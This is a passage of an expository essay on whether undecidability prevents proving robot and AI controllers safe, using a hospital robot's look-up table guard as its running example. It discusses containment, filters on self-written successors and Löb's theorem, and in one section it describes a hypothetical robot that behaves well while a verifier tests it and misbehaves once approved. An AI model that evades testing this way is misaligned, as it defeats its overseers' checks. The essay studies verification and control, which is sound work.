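The programmers leave occupied theatres out of the table. For every location $l$, every set of readings $O$ and every theatre $r$,

$$r\in O\;\Rightarrow\;r\notin T(l,O).$$

They can confirm this by checking the whole table. Three sensors have $2^3=8$ combinations of readings, so the table has 60 × 8 = 480 entries, which a computer can check almost instantly.

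The proof also needs four assumptions:

- If a theatre's sensor reads "empty" at the look-up stage, nobody is in that theatre when the robot crosses the threshold. This covers delay as well as accuracy, because a surgeon could walk in just after the reading. The hospital might need a lock or a warning light on the door.
- The robot moves only when the look-up stage commands it, and it goes straight to the location named. A porter who pushes it through the wrong door breaks this assumption.
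- The reasoner and the prover can't change the table, rewrite the look-up code or command the motors directly.
- The computer runs the program as written.

The last of these is never certain. *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (MIRI, 2013) gives the example of a cosmic ray hitting a transistor. Fallenstein, a researcher at the University of Bristol who had taken part in MIRI's workshops, recommends proving that the program behaves correctly on an ideal computer, then using error correction and probability to show that it will almost certainly behave correctly on a real one.

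The claim is that, for every $n$, the robot enters no occupied theatre during its first $n$ steps. The proof is by induction on $n$.

**Start.** When $n=0$ the robot has taken no steps, so it has entered nothing.

Suppose the claim holds for the first $n$ steps, and consider the next step. If the robot waits, it enters no room. If it moves, its destination is on the table's list for the current readings. A destination that isn't a theatre can't violate the requirement. If the destination is a theatre $r$, its sensor reads "empty", because the table never lists a theatre whose sensor reads "occupied". By the first assumption, nobody is inside $r$ when the robot crosses the threshold. So in every case, the robot has entered no occupied theatre in this step or any earlier one.

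The claim therefore holds for every $n$. Any violation would happen during some step, so the robot never violates the theatre requirement.

The proof places no condition on $c_n$, so it holds whether the prover returns a correct proof, runs out of time, or wrongly reports a proof because of a bug. It also holds if the robot's beliefs are false. This requirement doesn't depend on the two-second timer either, because if the prover never stops, the robot just stands in the corridor.

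The table keeps the robot out of the theatre but leaves its reasoning as unchecked as before. However, line 4 of the argument was that nobody can prove the controller safe, and the table is part of the controller. The step from line 3 to line 4 relied on the possibility that some unchecked reasoning leads the robot to conclude that theatre 2 is empty and go in. This robot may well reach that conclusion, but the table stops it from going in.

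In slides for a 2015 workshop, Fisher stressed that verifying the agent in a layered system covers the decisions the system makes, not the outcomes. For example, we can prove from the program alone that the robot never chooses to enter a theatre whose sensor reads "occupied". To prove that it never enters an occupied theatre, we also need assumptions about the sensors and motors.

The method works here because the requirement refers only to things the robot can look up, and because waiting is harmless. An aircraft, however, can't stop in mid-air, so its engineers have to derive a guard from a model of how it flies. Nobody could write a table for "never harm a patient". *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes verifying fairly simple decisions in well-understood systems as a popular research topic, but treats verifying the full range of decisions that an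 autonomous system might face as an unsolved problem, partly because people are unsure what the environment contains and how much they know about it. Those difficulties concern writing the specification and modelling the world, and they would remain if predicate logic were decidable.

### Where the argument is right

Suppose the managers also require the robot's reasoner to answer every query correctly, with "yes" or "no", in a finite time. No controller can meet this requirement. For any two-counter machine $M$, the formula $F_M$ from the previous section has the form $K\rightarrow\varphi$, so the managers could give it to the robot as a query. Such a robot would therefore solve the halting problem.

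Nobody can prove that a controller meets this requirement, for the simple reason that none does. That is quite different from a controller that is safe but whose safety is beyond proof. Small changes to the requirement also make a large difference:

| Requirement on the reasoner | Can a controller meet it? |
|---|---|
| Answer every query correctly with "yes" or "no" in finite time | No |
| Eventually answer "yes" to every query whose answer is yes, and never answer wrongly | Yes |
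| Eventually answer "no" to every query whose answer is no, and never answer wrongly | No |
| Never answer wrongly, but answer "unknown" when two seconds run out | Yes |

A controller can meet the last requirement by answering "unknown" every time, so managers who want a useful robot need a further requirement, such as a low rate of "unknown" on the queries that come up in practice. The theorem doesn't rule that out, because it concerns all queries and a hospital produces only some of them.

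### What a time limit costs

The induction proof allowed the robot's reasoner to propose anything or nothing, so the proof can't show that the robot ever delivers medicine. If the prover timed out on every query, the robot would stay at its charging dock.

To prove the delivery requirement, the programmers would have to show that the prover finds a proof in time whenever a delivery depends on it. They can do this for some kinds of query. For example, a short search will always settle whether a route exists between two of the 60 locations, and the programmers can measure the longest such search. But they can't do it for every query the managers might write because, as the previous section showed, no algorithm can compute a time limit long enough for every valid formula. Whatever limit the programmers calculate from a query's length, the robot will refuse some plans that would have worked.

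A longer limit reduces the number of missed goals, but the robot spends more time standing still while it searches. The robot could instead continue a hard search in the background while it does other work. Given unlimited time, the search would find a proof whenever one exists. But the robot's beliefs change during the search, and a proof based on this morning's ward list may be useless by the afternoon.

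Some requirements allow for missed answers. In one example from MIRI's interview with Fisher, a robot should have at least an 80% probability of replying within 30 seconds when somebody asks it for something. Undecidability doesn't stop a controller from meeting such a requirement, but a proof that it does would need information about which requests people make and how often.

Safety properties can also depend on what the reasoner concludes. Suppose the robot must never hand over a medicine that conflicts with one the patient already takes, and it has to work out conflicts from the patient's records and a set of pharmacy rules. Its programmers could write either of two policies:

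- Hand over the medicine only if the prover shows that there is no conflict.
- Hand over the medicine unless the prover shows that there is a conflict.

Both policies use the same logic and the same prover, and they differ only when the prover runs out of time. Under the cautious policy, the robot then keeps the medicine. To prove that it never hands over a conflicting one, the programmers have to assume that the records and rules are correct and show that the robot never accepts a false proof. A small program can check each proof, and that check always finishes. Because of undecidability, the robot will fail to deliver some medicines that are safe, but it won't deliver unsafe ones. Under the permissive policy, the robot hands over the medicine when time runs out. The programmers would have to show that the prover finds every conflict within two seconds, and they can't guarantee that in unrestricted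 predicate logic.

The cautious policy doesn't help when waiting is dangerous. A patient in anaphylactic shock needs adrenaline within minutes, so a robot that withholds it because a search timed out may do as much harm as one that delivers the wrong drug. Such a deadline is technically a safety property, like the thirty-minute deadline in the first section, but the robot can't meet it by doing nothing, as it could with a ban on an action. The argument from undecidability therefore applies to requirements to act on a conclusion that the reasoner may not reach in time.

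### Searching for a proof of safety

People who want to verify a controller can use predicate logic too. They write a theory, which is a list of axioms describing the program and the assumptions about its environment, and ask whether the safety requirement follows from it. If it does, a proof exists by the completeness theorem, and a search through all possible proofs will eventually find it. This is true even though predicate logic is undecidable, but nobody can say in advance how long the search will take.

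If the search hasn't found a proof, this shows nothing about the controller. The robot may be unsafe, the proof may be longer than those the search has reached so far, or the theory may lack an axiom. The last possibility is a common trap, and the theatre proof illustrates it. Let $V(n)$ mean that the robot has entered an occupied theatre by the end of step $n$. The two halves of the induction are

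$$\neg V(0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\forall n\,\big(\neg V(n)\rightarrow\neg V(s(n))\big).$$

These two axioms don't imply $\forall n\,\neg V(n)$, which means that the robot never enters an occupied theatre, though they seem to. A prover that works forward from them therefore derives $\neg V(0)$, $\neg V(s(0))$, $\neg V(s(s(0)))$ and so on forever, but never the general statement. Both axioms hold in a world with two objects, 0 and $a$, where $s(0)$ is 0, $s(a)$ is $a$, and $V$ is true of $a$ only, but $\forall n\,\neg V(n)$ is false there. The axioms allow a step like $a$ that the robot never reaches by counting up from 0.

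The missing axiom is the principle of induction for $V$:

$$\Big(\neg V(0)\wedge\forall n\,\big(\neg V(n)\rightarrow\neg V(s(n))\big)\Big)\rightarrow\forall n\,\neg V(n).$$

With this added, the proof takes one line. Only the verifiers' description of the robot has changed. If their search for a proof fails, verifiers can therefore look for a missing axiom, try an intermediate statement that is easier to prove, or redesign the controller to make the proof short.

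### Steinhardt and Fallenstein on LessWrong

In late 2013 a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, turned to whether undecidability matters in practice. It began under Luke Muehlhauser's post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013), which suggested that theoretical progress is often easier than people expect and gave MIRI's research as an example. Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student who had published on verification, thought MIRI was overselling its results. He was particularly doubtful about its interest in Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. One of his reasons was that he didn't think undecidability really comes up in practice, since researchers in program analysis routinely prove facts about how programs behave even though the general problem is undecidable.

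He later explained that, given a program and a specification, such an analyser may prove that the program satisfies the specification, produce a counterexample, or reach no verdict. It looks for conditions that are sufficient but not always necessary for the property, so its verdicts are never wrong, but it sometimes fails to reach one. Steinhardt thought the main question was how often it fails. If an AI proposes a change to its own code and the analyser reaches no verdict, the AI can propose a different change.

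Steinhardt also sketched a technique for avoiding undecidability. A programmer divides the infinitely many states of the world into finitely many pieces, and assumes that one piece can lead to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. The resulting diagram includes every transition that can happen, though it may also include some that can't. Because the diagram is finite, a program can search it completely. The theatre proof is a crude version of this technique. The robot can hold infinitely many sets of beliefs, but the proof allows the reasoner to propose anything, so only the 480 table entries matter.

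An anonymous commenter with a background in program analysis objected to the phrase "in practice". The commenter wrote that people in the field run into undecidability all the time and deal with it by designing algorithms, and even whole programming languages, in which the undecidable cases can't occur. This seems to me to describe the work behind Steinhardt's point more than it contradicts it.

Fallenstein replied in defense of MIRI's research and called the example from program analysis "pretty terrible". She objected that Steinhardt had attributed an elementary mistake to MIRI. She agreed that anyone who thinks the halting problem rules out program analysis is "misinformed". She gave two examples of programs that can verify an undecidable condition in some cases: one that searches for a proof in standard set theory, and a giant look-up table that holds the answer for every program below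 a certain length. She added that the work on Löb's theorem had nothing to do with getting around undecidability.

The two of them agreed that undecidability doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, but they disagreed about AI systems that rewrite themselves. Löb's theorem applies to any formal system strong enough to describe its own proofs. If such a system proves "if this system proves $P$, then $P$ is true", it also proves $P$. If such a system is consistent, it therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, because it would then also prove that 0 = 1 (take $P$ to be "0 = 1").

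In an interview with MIRI, Fallenstein explained why this might matter, using a simplified AI that acts only if it can prove that the outcome will be good. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to infer "this action is good" from "the successor has proved that this action is good". By Löb's theorem, it can't do that in general if both use the same formal system. Fallenstein didn't expect a real AI to prove that its actions would turn out well. But she thought that an AI that rewrites itself billions of times would need extreme confidence in nearly every rewrite, and that formal proof was the only known way to get it.

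Steinhardt replied that human reasoning seems nowhere near running into Löb's theorem, so the theorem was an odd place to start. Fallenstein asked whether he expected some other form of reasoning, closer to the human kind, to be safe enough for self-modification, and Steinhardt said that was essentially his view. Paul Christiano, whose result Steinhardt had cited as oversold, thought the appeal to program analysis was a bit unfair. He wrote that for programs that search for proofs, Gödel-style arguments show that we can't prove the kind of claims MIRI wanted, such as that a program's decisions are good because its beliefs match reality.

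The theatre proof avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the prover being right. It can also hold under some self-modification. Suppose the hospital lets the robot revise its table when the building changes, and a fixed program checks all 480 entries of each new table before the robot uses it. The induction still works because every table in use leaves out the occupied theatres. But if the robot may also replace the checking program with a more sophisticated one that accepts whatever it can prove safe, then to justify the replacement, the robot would need the kind of general trust in proofs that Löb's theorem rules out.

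A commenter called V_V raised a similar case in the same thread. A robot arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any action that might press the button. V_V asked what would happen if the robot could also rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. Fallenstein answered that the robot would be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because nobody had designed the module with self-modification in mind.

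MIRI later wrote, in a document published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers that reason about themselves was "in no way the goal". MIRI wanted to encourage better verification tools for critical components, and to show that useful self-reference is possible in practice even though Gödel's theorems rule it out in full generality.

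## Do theorems about arbitrary programs make the argument stronger?

A defender of the argument can use Rice's theorem instead of predicate logic. A controller is a program, and in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can settle, for every program, any nontrivial question about what the program does. His theorem applies to controllers as a class, whatever logic they reason in. Several authors have since adapted it to robots, weapons and superintelligent machines.

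### Rice's theorem

The theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as eventually printing a 0, rather than properties of its text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

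"Never enters an occupied theatre" is a property of this kind. To prove the theorem for it, take any two-counter machine $M$ and write a controller $C_M$ with two instructions:

1. Stand still and run $M$ inside the computer, one step at a time.
2. If $M$ halts, drive into theatre 2, whoever is inside.

Running $M$ has no effect outside the computer, so the robot does nothing forbidden while it follows the first instruction. It reaches the second exactly when $M$ halts. Therefore

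$$C_M\text{ is safe}\iff M\text{ never halts}.$$

Suppose a verifier could correctly determine whether any given controller is safe. We could then find out whether $M$ halts by running the verifier on $C_M$. That would solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists.

The same proof works for other properties. Consider a controller that stays idle forever. If it has the property, we pick a controller $N$ that lacks it and change the second instruction to "behave like $N$". The new controller has the property exactly when $M$ never halts. If the idle controller lacks the property, we pick an $N$ that has it, and the new controller has the property exactly when $M$ halts. The proof assumes that staying idle for a while at the start doesn't affect whether a controller has the property. This always holds in Rice's own setting, because he considered only what a program computes, not how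 long it takes.

### Finding a violation and proving there is none

If a controller is unsafe, some finite sequence of sensor readings leads it to the forbidden action. A tester can eventually identify any unsafe controller by simulating it on every possible sequence, running each simulation a little further in turn. No search can identify every safe controller, because running it alongside this one would decide safety, which is undecidable for arbitrary programs.

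In predicate logic, whenever the robot's plan guarantees the requirement, a proof of this exists by the completeness theorem. Engineers trying to confirm that a controller is safe have no such assurance that a proof exists. Rice's theorem does make the argument stronger in this respect.

So, as with invalid formulas, if a computer can check a formal system's proofs and the system never proves an unsafe controller safe, then there is at least one safe controller that the system cannot prove safe.

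Gödel's work gives an example. Suppose the robot stands still and searches through all the proofs of standard set theory, the system in which mathematicians can do nearly all their work, and drives into theatre 2 if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. This controller is safe exactly when set theory is consistent. Most mathematicians believe it is. If they're right, set theory can't prove the controller safe, because a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

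A stronger system, such as set theory with an added axiom that set theory is consistent, can prove the robot safe. More simply, the engineers can delete the instruction about theatre 2. The proof of safety then takes one line, and the robot behaves exactly as before if set theory is consistent.

### From programs to robots and agents

Rice's theorem is about programs that compute an output from an input, whereas a robot keeps responding to its sensors for as long as it is switched on. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved a version for such machines. Their robot repeats a cycle in which it reads an input $s$ and produces a behaviour $b$, always within a fixed number of instructions. It satisfies a property if every endless sequence

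$$(s_0,b_0)(s_1,b_1)(s_2,b_2)\ldots$$

that it can generate satisfies the property. They consider only properties they call regular. This means that a bad sequence stays bad if the robot idles for a while first, and that if idling forever is bad, nothing the robot did beforehand makes up for it. Both of the hospital's requirements are regular.

They proved that, for every regular, non-trivial property, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary robot program satisfies it. In the proof, the robot has to respond in each cycle, so it runs a few steps of $M$ per cycle in the background and changes its behaviour if $M$ halts. They also say that no algorithm can even list all the robots that satisfy the property. The theorem assumes that the robots have unlimited memory or a connection to an outside computer with unlimited memory.

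Jilk used a more abstract model, in which an agent is a computable policy that assigns an action to each history of earlier actions and observations, and a code of conduct is a set $G$ of good histories. He requires $G$ to be viable, meaning that an agent that has behaved well so far always has a good action available. He proves that, for any viable and non-trivial $G$, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary policy keeps to $G$. The theorem covers all computable policies, including absurd ones like $C_M$. Jilk warns that developers who prove their own agent safe by hand would need a new proof each time they revised the agent's program, and that a proof about a learning agent would have to cover everything the agent might observe.

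The best-known result of this kind is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program $R$ and input $D$, whether running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a Turing machine $T$ on an input $I$ and then calls a procedure that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when $T$ halts on $I$, so an algorithm that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem. HaltHarm is a fixed program that takes $T$ and $I$ as input, so even a single machine can give rise to an undecidable class of questions if it accepts arbitrary programs as input.

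To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could simulate every Turing machine and that its programming language would contain an operation that harms humans. They reject the reply that engineers could keep to a restricted class of programs, because they think a machine that is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a general-purpose language and the state of the world as its input.

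CSER disagrees, arguing that an AI could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary subroutines, because those tasks are not arbitrary. I think Alfonseca and colleagues' proof suggests a further reply. The proof depends on $T$ being harmless while it runs, which they justify by saying that a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it calls the harmful procedure after $T$ finishes. The hospital robot could run any program while deciding what to propose, and its table would still keep it out of occupied theatres. So a machine that can run every program can still provably meet a particular safety requirement.

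Some questions about a sufficiently expressive AI are undecidable, but whether it obeys its table need not be one of them. Broader claims about expressive systems tend to miss this distinction. For example, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways.

Yampolskiy goes furthest, extending the argument from verification to control. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, partly because of undecidability. He reasons that if nobody can establish in advance what a system will do, nobody can be sure of controlling it. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his 2012 advice that people should never let an AI out of confinement. But uncontrollability follows from undecidability only if controlling one system requires a method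 that works on all systems. The hospital doesn't need such a method, because it chooses which program its robot runs.

### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

The theorems so far are about verifiers that must answer yes or no. The program analysers that Steinhardt described may also answer "don't know".

Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this. It requires a strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, so a strategy that sometimes blocks a harmless action fails. They conclude that some errors will always remain in practice, even if the rate is tiny. That is true if unnecessary stops count as errors, but the number of harmful actions that get through can be zero.

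Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove a second theorem, about verifiers that both read the robot's program and test the robot. Such a verifier need not be an algorithm, but it must answer yes or no after finitely many rounds, and its verdict must not depend on which test it chose. The robot can follow the verifier's progress, so it can behave well during the test and wait for the verdict. If the verdict is "yes", the robot starts to misbehave, and if it is "no", the robot behaves well forever, so the verdict is wrong either way. A verifier that answered "don't know" would not be wrong about this robot.

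They also conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", programs on board a robot that stop it from acting unethically. I don't think the theorems show this, because a governor only has to block unethical actions, not judge whether the rest of the robot's program is ethical. The hospital robot's table does this for theatres. A governor for ethics in general would need a computable definition of "unethical", which is a separate problem.

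Some theorems apply even to systems that can abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, allow an AI system $A$ to answer "don't know" to any question. They call $A$ accurate if it is never wrong when it does answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They call it human-level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

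In the simplest case, $A$ always finishes and uses no randomness. A program $G$ can run $A$ on the question of whether $G$ always halts, then loop forever if $A$ outputs "yes" and stop at once if it outputs anything else. A "yes" would be false, so an accurate $A$ never outputs it, and $G$ halts. Anyone who assumes $A$ is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that $G$ halts, but $A$ can't output "yes". Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that $A$ always finishes and never enters such a state itself. They also extend it to systems that output calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

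For each system $A$, the theorem supplies one program $G$ that $A$ fails to certify, and $G$ calls $A$. A better system $A'$ could certify $G$ but would fail on a new program that calls $A'$. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases, and their proof does not rule out $A$ certifying the hospital robot, whose code never calls $A$. They suggest that self-referential calls may become plausible as systems grow more general. One example would be a controller that queries a verifier about its own safety and acts on the answer.

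The person's advantage over $A$ also comes from the extra assumption that $A$ is accurate. Suppose $A$ made the same assumption and answered "yes" whenever it could prove that a program halts. It would then prove that $G$ halts and answer "yes", which would make $G$ loop forever, so the assumption would be false.

### Programs that always halt

Another reply is to change what people build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. By "aligned" they mean that a given judge function $J(i,o)$ approves every output $o$ that the AI produces from an input $i$. They propose three measures:

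- Developers start with a finite set of components and operations that they have proved to have the desired property, and build everything else by combining these.
- They force the system to halt within a limited number of steps, for example with a counter.
- They run the judge on each output, and replace any output it rejects with one that it approves.

They argue that alignment and other properties are decidable for programs that are guaranteed to halt, though deciding them may take impractically long. Their example is a neural network that reads $L$ bits. The network always halts, so developers could in principle run it on all $2^L$ inputs and check each output.

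But halting by itself is not enough. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) had already proved a theorem that shows why. In its example, an engineer suspected of sabotage delivers software to control a railway switch. She hands over the source code and promises that the software runs in linear time, meaning that for some constant $c$ it takes at most $c\cdot n+c$ steps on any input of $n$ bits. A robot must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train towards workers on the track, and otherwise release her.

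Her promise rules out infinite loops, yet no algorithm can always make the right choice. Take any program $B$ and input $y$, and write switching software that does the following:

1. Read a string of bits and count them. Call the number $n$.
2. Run $B$ on $y$ for $n$ steps.
3. If $B$ has halted by then, send the train towards the workers. Otherwise stop without doing anything.

This software always finishes quickly. But some input string makes it deadly if and only if $B$ halts on $y$, because a long enough string gives $B$ enough time to finish. A robot that could always tell sabotaged software from sound software would therefore solve the halting problem.

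The theorem covers all linear-time programs and inputs of every length. Melo and colleagues' exhaustive check avoids the theorem only because they fix the input length. For a robot, this means limiting everything it will ever read, not just the time it takes over each decision. A counter that shuts the robot down after a set number of cycles would impose this limit, if each cycle reads a fixed number of bits.

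The question is then decidable, but checking every case is infeasible. If the hospital robot reads its three theatre sensors every ten seconds during an eight-hour shift, it takes 2,880 readings of three bits each, so there are $2^{8640}$ possible sequences. Melo and colleagues suggest $2^{80}$ as an example of a tractable limit.

The induction proof about the robot's table requires examining only 480 entries, and it covers all of those sequences and infinitely many longer ones. It doesn't require the robot to halt. So guaranteed halting doesn't make safety decidable, and a particular robot can be proven safe without it. The proof is short because the programmers put a simple check between the reasoner and the motors.

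Englert and colleagues recommend something closer to this. They want regulators to require the producer of an intelligent machine to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Under this rule, the robot at the railway would release the engineer only if she provided a valid proof. It might detain some honest engineers, but it would never release a saboteur, as long as the specification was right.

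Real computers have finite memory, which has a similar effect to forced halting. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so in principle a larger computer can work out everything it will ever do. Melo and colleagues don't rely on this, since one megabit allows about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states. Panigrahy and Sharan also have a theorem for the finite case. For any time limit $T$ and any accurate, trusted and deterministic system $A$, there is a program that people can prove, in a few lines, won't halt within $T$ steps. $A$ must answer "don't know" about it unless $A$ itself runs for nearly $T$ steps. So with a time limit, answering is no longer impossible but can require a long computation, at least for programs that call the verifier.

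Melo and colleagues' other two measures need assumptions of their own. Building from proven parts works only if combining the parts preserves the property. This is easy to show for halting, because a finite stack of layers that each halt must also halt. But combining parts often fails to preserve safety. If the hospital has two dispensing programs, each proven never to give a patient more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, a patient could still get 8 grams a day from the two together.

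Filtering the outputs depends on somebody writing a correct judge function that approves at least one output for every input. For the hospital robot, that output is "wait". The judge also evaluates only one output at a time, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that putting a language model in a loop, as developers do when they build an agent, can break the guarantee.

As another way to ensure halting, they suggest giving the AI a utility function

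$$U(t,s)=R(s)-C(t),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. Stopping then becomes the better choice, but only an AI that actually pursues $U$ will make it. Whether an AI pursues the objective its designers specified is exactly what Melo and colleagues set out to guarantee, so this version of the proposal is circular. A counter that the AI can't alter doesn't have the same problem.

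Gumbau Mezquita objects to the whole strategy, because a system that rewrites itself would need a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general algorithm for that. However, the theorem only rules out an algorithm that works for all formulas, and the formula for a particular design may still have an ordinary proof that covers every finite configuration. For example, the theatre proof works for a hospital with any finite number of rooms, as long as the table never permits a move into an occupied theatre.

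### Complexity and single actions

Munawar Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* is about single actions instead of whole programs. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. In Hasan's model, $x$ encodes a situation, the action an AI takes in it and the policy that applies, and $P(x)$ means the action complies with the policy.

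The theorem is that for any sound formal system $T$, once $n$ is large enough, $T$ proves no statement of the form

$$P(x)\wedge K(x)>n.$$

Suppose it did. A program could search through the proofs of $T$ until it found the first such statement, and then print $x$. The program contains only the rules of $T$ and the number $n$, so its length is a constant plus roughly $\log n$ bits. For large $n$ this is less than $n$, so $x$ has a description shorter than $n$ bits. This contradicts $T$'s proof that $K(x)>n$, because a sound system proves only true statements.

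Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant actions above a certain complexity. I don't think this follows. The only difficulty is proving $K(x)>n$, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be impossible for large $n$, but a verifier only has to prove $P(x)$. Suppose the last bit of $x$ records whether the robot is about to enter a theatre whose sensor reads "occupied", and the policy requires this bit to be 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful, and most of them are highly complex. A verifier can still certify every one of them by checking that bit.

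Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each action. This may be good engineering, but it wouldn't get around the supposed limit. The proof has to be in some formal system, and if that system is $T$ and $T$ really couldn't prove $P(x)$, there would be no proof of $P(x)$ to attach.

### Controllers that write their successors

Restricting the class of controllers becomes harder if a controller can write its own replacement. Jilk proposes a filter that checks each proposed action against the code of conduct $G$ and replaces any that violates it with a good action. If an agent can build successors, $G$ must permit it to build only those that will also keep to $G$. If the agent can write any program, checking this means deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe, so $G$ becomes undecidable and no filter can enforce it exactly. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to carry the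 same filter. He notes that this limits the possible successors, and he isn't sure that an algorithm could always recognise whether an agent had installed the filter.

Gumbau Mezquita proves a theorem about the same situation. Let $\Phi$ be a computable rule that turns each program $x$ into its next version, $\Phi(x)$. Suppose $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program $x$, whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ are either both safe or both unsafe. He infers that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

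The theorem covers all starting programs under a rule that breaks at least one of them. Designers can choose a better rule, such as having a fixed program check each new version of the hospital robot's table. Gumbau Mezquita regards such protections as a sacrifice of generality, and the robot does give up the option of replacing the checking program.

If the robot could replace that program too, it would meet the obstacle from Löb's theorem that Fallenstein described: a controller that reasons in a consistent formal system $T$ can't give general approval to a successor that also uses $T$. This obstacle is separate from undecidability, and would remain even if every proof the controller needed were short and easy to find. It arises when the controller lets the successor act alone, because the controller then has to approve proofs that don't exist yet. If the successor instead presents a finished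 proof that an action is safe, the controller avoids the obstacle by checking that proof line by line, without having to trust the successor.

A controller can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. If it uses $T$ together with an axiom stating that whatever $T$ proves safe is safe, it can approve a successor that uses $T$ alone. But that successor can't approve another that uses $T$ in the same way, so each generation has to be weaker than the one before. Jilk mentions other solutions, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff and by Nik Weaver, and says that all of them limit what the agent or its successors can do.

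Engineers, unlike the controller, don't have to reason in $T$. They can use a stronger system to prove that the controller and a given successor are safe, even if the controller can't prove that its successor is safe.

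## Which restricted logics can be decided, and what can a controller still express in them?

Church and Turing's theorem applies to predicate logic as a whole, but algorithms can decide many of its fragments, which are parts of the logic that allow only certain formulas. If one of these fragments can express the hospital robot's goals, the programmers can confine the robot to it, and an algorithm can then answer every query in finite time.

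### Why restriction helps

To find out whether its beliefs $K$ guarantee a requirement $\varphi$, the robot can look for a counterexample, a world in which $K\wedge\neg\varphi$ is true. In many fragments of predicate logic, though not in the full logic, every satisfiable formula is true in some world no larger than a limit computable from the formula's length, so the robot only has to try worlds up to that size.

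Even if nobody knows such a size, a fragment is decidable if every satisfiable formula in it is true in some finite world. Logicians call this the finite model property. The robot can then search for a proof and for a finite counterexample at the same time, and one of the searches has to stop. Full predicate logic lacks this property, as the formula about moments in time showed.

### Propositional logic and the price of a fixed world

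The simplest fragment has no quantifiers and no variables for objects, only whole statements such as "theatre 2 is occupied", joined by "and", "or" and "not". With $n$ statements there are $2^n$ combinations of true and false, and a program can try them all. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination makes a formula true, is NP-complete. This means a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and a fast method for finding solutions would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

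If the robot's world is fixed and finite, its programmers can translate any first-order rule into propositional logic by writing out every case. Take a ward with 20 rooms, 50 patients and 30 medicines, and the rule that the robot hands a patient a medicine only if it is prescribed for that patient and the patient belongs in that room:

$$\forall r\,\forall p\,\forall m\,\big(\mathit{Hands}(m,p,r)\rightarrow \mathit{Prescribed}(m,p)\wedge \mathit{In}(p,r)\big).$$

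This becomes 20 × 50 × 30 = 30,000 propositional instances. Now suppose that some medicines leave traces in the air, so the robot must not hand one over in a room where anybody is allergic to it. That rule needs a second patient variable:

$$\forall r\,\forall p\,\forall q\,\forall m\,\big(\mathit{Hands}(m,p,r)\wedge \mathit{In}(q,r)\rightarrow\neg\,\mathit{Allergic}(q,m)\big).$$

It has 1.5 million instances, 50 times as many. If the programmers also want a separate copy of each instance for each of the 2,880 ten-second steps in a shift, they need 4.32 billion.

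The programmers can reduce the number of instances by introducing a predicate $\mathit{Given}(m,r)$, meaning that the robot hands $m$ to somebody in room $r$, and splitting the rule in two. The first rule is that if the robot hands $m$ to $p$ in $r$, then $\mathit{Given}(m,r)$ holds. The second is that if $\mathit{Given}(m,r)$ holds, nobody in $r$ is allergic to $m$. Each rule has only one patient variable, so together they have 60,000 instances instead of 1.5 million.

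Wording can't remove the other drawback, which is that a proof about these 50 patients no longer applies when the ward admits a fifty-first.

### "Exists, then for all"

A richer fragment, the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, keeps the quantifiers but requires every "there exists" to come before every "for all" and allows no function symbols. The robot tests whether $K\wedge\neg\varphi$ is satisfiable, so this combined formula must have that form.

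Suppose $K$ contains two rules about the robot's table of permitted moves:

$$\forall r\,\forall t\,\big(\mathit{Enters}(r,t)\rightarrow \mathit{Listed}(r,t)\big)$$

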